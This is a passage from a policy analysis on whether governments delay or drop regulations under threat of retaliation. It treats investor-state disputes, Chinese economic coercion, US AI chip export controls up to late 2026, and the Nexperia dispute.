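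New Zealand's delay in requiring plain tobacco packaging is a well-known example. Australia had required plain packs since December 2012, and the tobacco company Philip Morris had brought an investment claim against it. In February 2013 New Zealand's government announced that it would adopt plain packaging too, but would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law. A tribunal dismissed the Philip Morris claim in December 2015, and New Zealand's parliament passed its own law in September 2016. Tienhaara calls this kind of delay cross-border chill, because the claim was against another country.

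This sequence is useful evidence because the law went ahead after the threat had receded. If ministers had only wanted an excuse to drop the policy, they could have found another. Researchers can look for the same pattern in other cases. If a government revives a shelved measure after a foreign state withdraws a threat, the threat was probably a real reason for the delay.

One case cannot show how common regulatory chill is, so researchers have also compared many disputes. In *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023) found that governments abandoned nearly 24 per cent of a sample of regulations that investors had challenged before tribunals. The treaties do not require this, since a government that loses must pay compensation but can keep its rule.

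Some of those governments might have abandoned their rules anyway, so the percentage alone is not proof that the claims were the cause. A 2019 working paper by Moehlecke and colleagues on disputes from 1987 to 2017 offers better evidence because it compares investors. It found that governments were more likely to undo a regulation when the company came from a country deeply integrated into global value chains, the networks of firms that make parts of a product in different countries. All these companies could use tribunals, but some had more economic leverage than others. The result fits the prediction that exposed governments give way more often. The study does not cover rules that governments never adopted, so it understates chill.

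Interviews can uncover some of these missing cases. IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* describes a study based on interviews with 51 policy insiders, mainly in Ontario and mostly current or former officials in environment or trade ministries. The study found that the risk of investor claims had changed how ministries vetted proposals, a stage at which officials can narrow a rule before the public hears of it.

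Other evidence points to a smaller effect. In a survey of Canadian regulators responsible for health, safety and the environment, only 12 per cent knew of any threatened investment disputes, and Canada's rules in these areas became stricter between 1998 and 2013. PoliSciData's *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules* summarises a statistical study which found that disputes significantly delayed two anti-smoking rules, but that the effect was far more limited than critics had assumed. Regulatory chill seems to occur, but mainly in the rules that companies fight hardest.

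The methods used to study investors' claims against governments also apply to threats from states. A researcher studying AI policy could compare governments that face the same threat but depend on the rival to different degrees, ask officials who reviews draft rules for foreign reactions, and observe what happens when a threat ends. The size of the effect may differ, however, because an investor can win only compensation, while a foreign state can choose how much harm to do and whether to stop.

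### How often Chinese coercion works

Researchers have looked for patterns in China's use of economic pressure, but their counts of cases depend on what they include. *China's Economic Sanctions* (Kuno, 2021) lists 17 cases since 2010 in which China imposed sanctions or warned of them. Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade* describes a 2026 book that collects more than 600 cases, many of them against companies and individuals.

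*Just Do It* (2024) identifies 31 episodes between 1990 and 2023 in which China used or threatened sanctions in response to what it saw as threats to its national security. In 27 of them, China imposed sanctions without acknowledging them. In 2002, for instance, it closed its border with Mongolia during a visit by the Dalai Lama and blamed "technical issues". In the other four, China openly threatened sanctions over American arms sales to Taiwan but did not impose them. *Just Do It* argues that China prefers sanctions it can deny because they are harder to challenge under World Trade Organization rules.

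This habit makes Chinese pressure hard to study with Drezner's method, which depends on open threats. If Beijing punishes without warning, other governments have to infer from past cases what it will punish next. APF Canada reports the journalist Bethany Allen's argument that much of coercion's effect comes from companies and governments censoring themselves to avoid becoming the next example. Between 2019 and 2021 China created more formal tools, including an export control law and a list of "unreliable" foreign companies, which should make its later threats easier to observe.

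Reynolds and Goodman examined eight cases since 2010 and concluded that Chinese coercion "simply is not very effective". By a rough count from their case summaries, China succeeded in one of the eight cases on a strict definition and four on a generous one. Mongolia mostly met China's demands after the Dalai Lama visited again in 2016, expressing regret and indicating that it would not invite him back. Three other governments gave some ground. Japan released a Chinese fishing captain but did not apologise, South Korea stated the three noes, and Canada exchanged prisoners with China after arresting an executive of the technology company Huawei. A briefing in the European Parliament's *China's economic coercion* series likewise reports that China failed to reorient its targets' policies in most cases.

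The true rate could be higher. Reynolds and Goodman chose varied cases instead of a random sample, and they left out threats that China never carried out. They accept that coercion probably deters other countries but say this is hard to measure. Poor countries may also be more likely to give way, as The Diplomat's *China’s Coercion Is Most Effective Against Poorer Countries* (2023) argues. The article covers few such cases and relies partly on the example of large companies, which depend on China in a similar way and usually give in.

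China's economic pressure often failed because China limited its own losses. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China blocked Australian coal, which it could easily buy elsewhere, but not iron ore, because Australia supplied over 60 per cent of China's iron ore imports. Australia lost about $4 billion of exports in the targeted sectors but recovered $3.3 billion by selling to other markets. Research on sanctions suggests that they begin to influence a target when they cost it about 2 per cent of national income, and the losses in all eight cases were well below that level. These cases fit the model in which a threat to retaliate is believable only if the rival can bear the losses it would cause itself.

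Another reason for caution in applying these results to AI rules is that disputes over Taiwan and Tibet account for 58 per cent of the episodes in *Just Do It*, and a government can rarely make a partial concession on such matters. The 31 episodes exclude the aviation dispute, although China froze billions of dollars of orders and the EU then suspended the part of the scheme that Beijing opposed. China had many allies in that dispute, so that case is not typical either. But technical rules are easier to narrow than positions on sovereignty, so a record built mainly on sovereignty disputes may underestimate how often governments will narrow technical rules.

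### When governments gave way

The table applies the five tests to the main cases. South Korea has two rows because the deployment and the three noes had different outcomes.

| Case | Measure ready | Means and signal | Retreat | Foreign response given as reason | Domestic causes weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU charge on foreign flights | Yes | Yes | Partial | Not officially; a minister cited the threat | Probably |
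| Canada's digital tax | Yes | Yes, from an ally | Full | Yes | Yes |
| THAAD deployment | Yes | Yes | None | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| South Korea's three noes | No known plan | Yes | Uncertain | Partly | Unclear |
| Finland's government, 1958 | Yes, in office | Yes | Full | Yes, by the Agrarians | Disputed |
| New Zealand's plain packaging | Yes, announced | Yes, from companies | Delay | Yes | Probably |

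Canada and Finland gave way completely. Each depended heavily on a much larger neighbour that could quickly do it serious harm, and each could end its dispute with a single decision that was not vital to its security. Mongolia was in a similar position when it promised not to invite the Dalai Lama back.

The EU could narrow its measure because the flights that foreign governments objected to were easy to separate from the rest. The ICAO negotiations also gave the EU a respectable reason to retreat and let it present the change as temporary. New Zealand had less to lose by waiting than by abandoning its policy, because the Australian cases would eventually show how large the legal risk was.

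South Korea kept a measure that it considered necessary for its defence and that its main ally supported. Australia also refused to back down, and its exporters could sell most of the affected goods elsewhere. Both governments had already suffered much of the punishment by the time they could have given in, whereas Canada gave in before the United States had imposed any new penalty over the tax.

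## The record of US chip export controls towards China

The chip dispute between the United States and China is the closest parallel in AI policy to the trade disputes that Drezner counted. Both governments have made threats, carried out some and suspended others, usually on publicly recorded dates.

The United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has expanded them since, though not steadily, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. China's ban on mineral exports in December 2024 followed one of these expansions. The ban covered gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and China also tightened its checks on graphite exports to the United States, VOA reports.

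In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. This was a large concession, but the protests that Morrison Foerster mentions came from industry and from American partners and allies, so it would be wrong to count the decision as a US retreat under Chinese pressure.

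### Rare earths and the Busan truce

In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements. Manufacturers outside China soon ran short of rare earth magnets, and in May Ford stopped making its Explorer SUV in Chicago for a week. Although the dispute was about tariffs, the shortages gave American officials reason to raise their estimates of both the probability that China would retaliate against chip controls and the harm that retaliation would do.

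In April the administration had also blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. In July Nvidia said it would resume those sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the resumption was part of negotiations over rare earths and magnets, according to The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says*.

The same article cites a Financial Times report that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had instructions to avoid tough moves on China so as not to disrupt trade talks or Trump's efforts to meet Xi Jinping. Lutnick's statement is better evidence because he made it on the record. The Financial Times relied on current and former officials, and Reuters could not immediately verify its account.

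If there was a pause, it ended on 30 September with the Affiliates Rule. On 9 October China announced much wider rare earth controls, which covered some goods that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese materials. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese exports from November. He and Xi agreed on a truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

*China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (Lowenkron, 2025) reports the White House's account of the bargain. China would suspend the October controls for a year, issue general licences for several minerals, end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain and buy soybeans. The United States would drop the 100 per cent tariff and halve the tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. It would also roll back its recent expansion of curbs on Chinese companies, a step the White House presented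 as the exchange for China's pause of its controls on rare earth magnets.

Neither government permanently gave up its trade restrictions. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on mineral exports for American military use remain in place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in September 2026 that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027 instead of ending in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

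The two sides then renewed their suspensions at almost the same time. BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January. On 9 November, China announced that it would suspend extra tariffs, special port fees and export controls on 16 American entities for two more months, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

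### The Affiliates Rule and the shelved curbs

The Affiliates Rule does well on the five tests. It was already in force, China had the means to respond and used them, and the United States suspended the rule within six weeks. The evidence for the motive is the White House's description of the exchange. The Wire China went further, reporting that China's restrictions had "forced" Washington to delay the rule.

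The legal texts give no motive, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) records that BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule. Companies that disliked tracing their customers' ownership may have lobbied in private, but their formal objections did not cause the extension. Such complaints would also not explain why the suspension now ends on the same day as the truce.

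It is harder to say how much China's rare earth controls achieved on their own. The suspension was part of a package that also covered tariffs and soybeans, and either side might have settled for a different mix. Some American officials may even have valued the rule from the beginning as something to trade. If so, China's controls still influenced when the United States suspended the rule, but did not make it give up a measure it badly wanted to keep.

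The evidence is weaker for a group of measures that the administration reportedly shelved before Trump's planned visit to Beijing in April 2026. Reuters reported on them on 12 February, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026). The measures included a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centres, according to the Reuters report as carried by The Standard. Others would have covered TP-Link's routers, the American internet business of two more Chinese carriers, and Chinese electric trucks and buses.

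These measures would have kept Chinese products and companies out of American networks rather than controlled chip exports. If fear of Beijing stopped them, that fear affects how the United States protects its own AI infrastructure as well as what it sells abroad. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, found it ironic that Washington was letting Beijing gain leverage in data centres and telecoms while trying to escape Beijing's leverage over rare earths.

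Reuters relied on unnamed sources, whose accounts support more than one explanation. Two of them said that after the truce, the leadership told the staff who police foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". But two also said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had moved slowly for much of 2025, before the truce, because he wanted support from the White House and Lutnick. TP-Link had also suggested ways for the Commerce Department to regulate its routers less strictly. The department told Reuters that it was actively using its powers against foreign technology risks, but did not comment on the change of focus.

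Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, was not surprised by the retreat. She told Reuters that Beijing had made it very clear that stable relations meant no more export controls or other restrictive technology measures. She said China's leverage over rare earths "ties the president's hands". Cutler was judging from outside the administration, but if she is right, Beijing did not need to threaten each measure separately.

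### A delay that the president explained

A third case came to light in November 2026. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. Bessent said publicly that three departments, including his own, and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

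Trump told reporters on 16 November that Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing because acting sooner could have led to a "blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. This is the most direct statement in the record of chip controls linking a delay to fear of China's reaction.

Unnamed officials similarly told Axios that colleagues had pressed Lutnick to act since autumn 2025, and that he resisted because a listing could escalate trade tensions (IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash*). Trump had reportedly approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, when Lutnick warned of a trade war (Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*). The Commerce Department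 denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

There are other possible reasons for the delay. Lutnick was reportedly close to Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, stood to gain from lenient controls, and Trump was defending a member of his cabinet when he gave his explanation. Commerce may also have wanted to wait for a criminal investigation. In a joint statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had begun to investigate Megaspeed in 2024 and that Justice later took the lead. They added that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, which would have reduced the effect of the delay.

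Commerce finally listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026. Former White House official Chris McGuire said in Schneider's podcast *Jensen Returns* that BIS had not attached a foreign direct product rule to the entry, which would extend American controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

| Test | Affiliates Rule | Curbs reported shelved | Megaspeed listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure ready | Yes, in force | Partly; several were proposals | Yes, with the president's reported approval |
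| Means and signal | Yes | Yes, a general warning | Yes, a general warning |
| Retreat | Suspended | On hold, according to unnamed sources | Delayed about a year |
| Foreign response given as reason | By the White House, not in the legal text | By unnamed sources | By the president |
| Domestic causes weaker | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |

The pressure also worked differently across the three cases. China had to carry out a threat to get the Affiliates Rule suspended. In the other two cases, which came later, American officials held back without any new Chinese measure, if the accounts are right. This fits Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions. The officials may have learned what to expect from China during the clash of October 2025.

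### Selling the H20 and H200

The administration had reasons, apart from any threat, to allow the sale of a chip it could have withheld. Nvidia wanted the revenue. Huang said in 2025 that a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion was "effectively closed" to American industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He also argued that sales served the national interest because Chinese companies that can buy American chips will come to depend on American technology. Otherwise, he reasons, they will have to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which will improve while shielded from competition and then challenge American firms abroad.

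Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, predicts the opposite, that sales would boost China's chip industry. Both men have a commercial interest in the answer, since Huang sells the chips and Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers that would use them. But the argument about dependence can influence officials even if it is wrong. Many could have supported sales for this reason even if China had no rare earths.

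There is good evidence that the foreign threat mattered in the case of the H20. The administration restricted the chip in April 2025 and reversed the restriction in July, after the rare earth shortages and during trade talks, and Lutnick linked the reversal to the negotiations. But his statement doesn't show that Beijing had asked for the H20. If the administration had reversed the restriction to please Nvidia, it would still have had good reason to describe the decision as part of a negotiation.

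The evidence on the H200, a more powerful chip, points to commercial motives. In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. In January BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences and began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the conditions: exports to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity the seller shipped to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and a 25 per cent tariff applied when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

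Kessler justified the decision by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Huang's argument. The decision also followed months of lobbying by Huang. The tariff brought in some money, but little by government standards. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Even if the tariff had applied to their full price, it would have raised $600 million.

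Beijing's behaviour is another reason to doubt that it used threats to gain access to the H200. It restricted imports of the chip to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese permission to enter the mainland, although several large internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. A government that had used its leverage over minerals to get these chips would probably have let more of them in. If it had instead wanted the right to buy them in future, it should have objected strongly to losing that right. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, without saying why, and a week later China extended its suspension of the minerals ban.

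The retaliation and commercial explanations are compatible, since a threat from Beijing may have strengthened the case of officials who already wanted to sell. But the H200 decision does not pass the fifth test, because lobbying and the dependence argument explain it at least as well as fear of retaliation does.

### The remote access rule

Before November 2026, American rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent time on the same chips in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and that smuggled chips would supply another 7 per cent.

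BIS released a rule on 16 November to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The limit also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of these places.

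Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals just over 750 H100s. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for modest work, but not the many thousands needed to train a frontier model.

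Several provisions make the limit hard to avoid:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider cannot split a Chinese customer's chips among several sites.
- The limit applies to chips that are already abroad if their use changes. Providers that were over it when the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence, or until about 17 February 2027.
- A licence is also necessary if the provider uses the chips to train models for Chinese companies or to supply models to them, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
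- "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and suppliers must treat a buyer's refusal to give enough information about its customers as a warning sign.

BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement applies even if no Chinese customer is involved, though companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exception. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that BIS may impose import restrictions or other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion.

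The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including controls on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But nobody had been enforcing those provisions, so the rule almost entirely tightened restrictions for Chinese customers. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese company Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

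### Why Washington went ahead

Chinese officials warned against further chip restrictions the week before BIS released the rule. Trump left for Asia on the day of the release and was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen within days. If fear of retaliation reliably governed American chip policy, BIS would probably have delayed the rule.

Domestic political pressure on the administration to act had grown. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and advocates of tougher policy had gained momentum. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, so the administration risked having to accept a law it had not written. On 12 November Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American intelligence agencies reportedly suspect of spying for China. The allegation is unproven. On 13 November Bessent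 publicly criticised the Commerce Department.

The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. Officials can hardly have written such a complicated regulation in four days, and Axios's sources say that Trump had approved action a week before the resignation, as well as twice before the elections. If that is right, the main obstacle had been a single department, until others took over its work in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

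The Treasury, the department behind the rule, was well placed to judge how Beijing might retaliate, because Bessent had negotiated the extension of the truce with China's vice premier. It must have considered the risk of retaliation acceptable. Lutnick apparently did not, and an outsider cannot tell whether he was more cautious, less well informed or more sympathetic to Nvidia.

In the simple model, a large enough benefit can outweigh an unchanged threat. The rule closed the largest known gap in controls that the United States had maintained since 2022, and the elections and the scandal added political pressure to act. These reasons could explain the rule even if American officials were still worried about minerals.

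### China's warning and its restraint

China's Commerce Ministry issued its warning on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

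A week later the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January 2027. This is more informative than an ordinary failure to retaliate, because the suspension was about to expire. China could have punished the United States by letting it lapse, without announcing a new restriction or taking the blame for breaking the truce.

Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg report, gives several explanations. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient while different American agencies worked out what they wanted. Xi also has reason to avoid a crisis abroad because he faces a leadership congress in 2027. The day before the extension, Nvidia had reinstated Huang after lobbying by Trump. Former CIA official Dennis Wilder thought this had reassured Beijing that Trump still believed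 in selling chips to China. But Wilder also thought China had probably planned the extension earlier, and Bloomberg found no evidence linking the two events.

Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move went further. This explanation best fits how leverage works, because a cut-off would have pushed American buyers to find other suppliers and used up China's strongest threat on a rule whose effect still depends on enforcement. China also lost little by waiting, since the providers already serving Chinese customers do not need licences until February.

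The episode shows that the United States can adopt a major chip control during a truce without immediate punishment, but not that the threat was empty. The truce ends on 10 January, the minerals suspension ends on 27 January, and the grace period for existing data centres ends about three weeks after that. Both governments will soon have to decide again, when the rule's costs are much clearer.

Other disputes could affect those decisions. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and China reserved the right to respond. According to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that the administration would tighten chip controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

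Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. His testimony may provide better evidence about why Commerce delayed the Megaspeed listing, since senators can question him under oath.

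### Designing and timing controls

The controls that Washington traded away or suspended were mostly new. BIS could suspend the Affiliates Rule with a short notice and no public consultation, and few companhad yet reorganised their business around it. Older and more central controls survived the truce. The United States still bars the sale of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, to China. In June 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead.

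Age is probably not the only reason the central controls survived. Governments defend hardest what they value most, so the survival of these controls does not prove that China could never get them lifted by offering more. The H20 and H200 decisions also loosened restrictions on older chips. The safest conclusion is that a marginal control is at risk of being bargained away when it is new, easy to suspend and important enough to Beijing to be worth a concession.

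Announcing a rule just before a summit does not determine whether it survives either. The Affiliates Rule was announced a month before the Busan summit and became part of the deal, while the remote access rule was announced days before the Shenzhen summit and stayed in force. One difference is that in 2025 China responded with controls that Washington urgently wanted removed. In 2026 it offered to maintain a suspension it had already granted, which gave Washington less reason to make a new concession. The Treasury's support and Congress's attention also made the remote access rule harder to withdraw.

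A government that expects retaliation can prepare for it before acting. Stockpiles and alternative suppliers would have reduced the harm from the October 2025 controls, and The Wire China reported that both governments were rushing to reduce their exposure after Busan. A truce can justify its concessions if it gives a government time to do this. It is much less useful if Washington only uses the time to delay new rules, because Chinese companies can also prepare. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule gives them more than a year to move business to subsidiaries that the Entity List does not name.

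Bargaining with security rules causes problems even when the deal is good. Beijing learned in 2025 that rare earth controls could get an American rule suspended, which makes it more likely to use them again. American officials have an incentive to issue rules that they expect to trade away, and Chinese experts quoted by Ma already accuse Washington of doing so. Exporters do not know whether they will have to check who owns their customers after 10 January. The government will also find it harder to persuade anyone that a rule is vital to national security after suspending it in a deal that included soybeans.

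Congress could protect controls from this kind of bargaining by writing them into law. Some pending bills would let members review licences for advanced chips, and Schneider and his guests discuss laws that would compel BIS to refuse those licences. Beijing would gain less by threatening a president who could not loosen the controls. But the president would also lose a way to end a crisis, and in Drezner's model, deadlocks last longer when the two sides cannot divide what they are arguing about.

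Such a law would have done little about Megaspeed. BIS already had the power to act and, reportedly, the president's approval, but the department delayed for about a year. To limit the influence of foreign threats, lawmakers would also have to set deadlines for enforcement decisions and require officials to explain why they missed them.

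## How US allies have met the threat of Chinese retaliation

The United States doesn't make everything an advanced chip factory needs, so the strength of its export controls depends on other governments. ASML builds its lithography machines in the Netherlands, and Japanese companies make equipment and chemicals for several other steps. If the Dutch or Japanese government holds back from restricting these exports for fear of Chinese retaliation, American policy becomes weaker even if American officials don't share that fear.

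Export controls are weakened by backfilling, in which a supplier in one country sells what another country's control has withheld. If the US bars its firms from selling China a machine for testing chips, and a Japanese firm makes a similar one, the American firms lose customers, but the control barely hinders China. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so a Dutch refusal is enough to deny them to China. Where firms from several countries compete, all of their governments have to refuse.

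Japan and the Netherlands did not fully match the American controls of October 2022, according to Capital Brief's *China warns Japan of severe retaliation over chip controls*, and China imported almost $26 billion of chipmaking equipment in the first seven months of 2024, a record. Firms in allied countries probably made some of those sales in place of American firms. But Chinese firms also had good reason to stock up before the next round of controls, so the total doesn't show how many sales American firms lost to allied competitors.

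### Three suppliers and one threat

Suppose three countries make similar machines. If all three stop selling them to a rival, each gains 10 in security and loses sales worth 2, for a net gain of 8. If only one or two stop, the rival buys from the remaining suppliers and no country gains security. Once two countries have stopped, the third could gain 4 by taking over their sales, but it would gain 8 by stopping too, so it joins them.

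Now suppose the rival can punish whichever country moves first, reducing that country's payoff by 9. The first mover then loses 1 overall, even if the others are certain to follow. So none of the three will start, although together they would gain 15.

| Outcome | First mover | Second supplier | Third supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls exports | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All control, no punishment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
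| All control, first mover punished | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| The same, and each follower pays the first mover 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| All move on the same day and share the punishment | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A fairly small payment is enough to change the first mover's choice, because the followers gain so much from the control. Adopting the control on the same day also works if the rival can only divide the same total punishment among all three countries.

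A joint response changes the rival's choice instead. Suppose that punishing the first mover would cost the rival 4 in lost trade and have an even chance of stopping a control that would cost it 20. The expected gain of 10 exceeds the cost of 4, so the threat is believable. If the other two suppliers promised to respond with restrictions that would cost the rival another 8, punishment would cost it 12, more than it could expect to gain. But the rival may doubt the promise, because the two suppliers it hadn't punished would have to give up some of their own trade to keep it.

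Competition among allies can break up such a group even if the rival threatens nobody. If sales to the rival were worth 5 to each supplier instead of 2, the last to decide would earn 10 by backfilling and only 5 by joining, so the group would fail. A promise of protection against Beijing would not relieve this pressure.

*The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) describes a similar "first-mover penalty" for countries that shift their supply chains out of China. The first country to leave pays for new factories and loses access to the Chinese market, while the others wait and benefit later. Tan recommends joint investment so that countries can leave at the same time.

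### The Netherlands and Nexperia

The best-documented case of Chinese retaliation against a US ally involves Nexperia, a Dutch company whose chips are unrelated to frontier AI. It makes simple chips for cars and appliances, such as those that operate windscreen wipers and windows. Wingtech, a Chinese technology group, bought Nexperia in 2018. Nexperia made most of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, in Europe, but more than 70 per cent of its chips had to go through China for assembly, testing or packaging, according to Tan.

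The United States acted first, putting Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. By June 2025, American officials had reportedly told the Dutch government that Nexperia would remain subject to US controls unless it replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and separated itself further from Wingtech (Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025)). The Affiliates Rule then extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia.

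On 30 September 2025, the day Washington published that rule, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law. His order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future as a European enterprise or Europe's supply of chips. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cited "serious governance shortcomings" and said the order was not directed at any country. The government's later *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) accused Nexperia's chief executive of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity.

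The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes over how companies are run, also intervened at the request of some of Nexperia's board members. It suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee. The government says it had no part in that decision.

The official reason may be sincere, but American pressure very likely played a part. According to court documents cited by Tan, Dutch officials told Nexperia it might win an exemption from the American restrictions if it removed Zhang. The Dutch notice of 6 November itself mentions efforts to secure Nexperia's exemption from the Affiliates Rule.

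China retaliated in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors. The effects on car makers, which Transport Topics' *Global Carmakers Brace for Production Cuts on Chip Shortage* (2025) collected at the end of the month, came quickly but varied a good deal:

- Honda shut its plant in Mexico on 28 October and halved output at its Canadian factory.
- Volkswagen had enough parts to keep its German plants running for about another week, and Nissan had enough to last until the first week of November.
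- Mercedes-Benz had enough for the short term, and Toyota reported only a limited effect.
- The European car makers' association warned on 29 October that its members might have to halt production within days.

The dispute over Nexperia eased through a deal between the United States and China, not one that the Netherlands negotiated. Trump and Xi agreed on their truce on 30 October, and two days later China announced that it would ease the block on Nexperia. Karremans said on 6 November that China and the United States had informed the Netherlands of their deal, and that he trusted chips would reach customers over the coming days. He suspended the order on 19 November. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described China's steps to restore supply as "a show of goodwill" and the suspension as a constructive step in response.

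On the five tests, the order looks like a measure that a government withdrew under pressure from a rival. It was in force, China had the means to respond and used them, and the government suspended the order after seven weeks with an explanation that refers to China's conduct. But by then the Dutch government had other reasons to suspend it. Washington had suspended the Affiliates Rule, so Nexperia no longer needed an exemption, and the court's measures still kept Zhang out of the company without the minister's order. The government therefore gave up much less by suspending the order than it would have in October.

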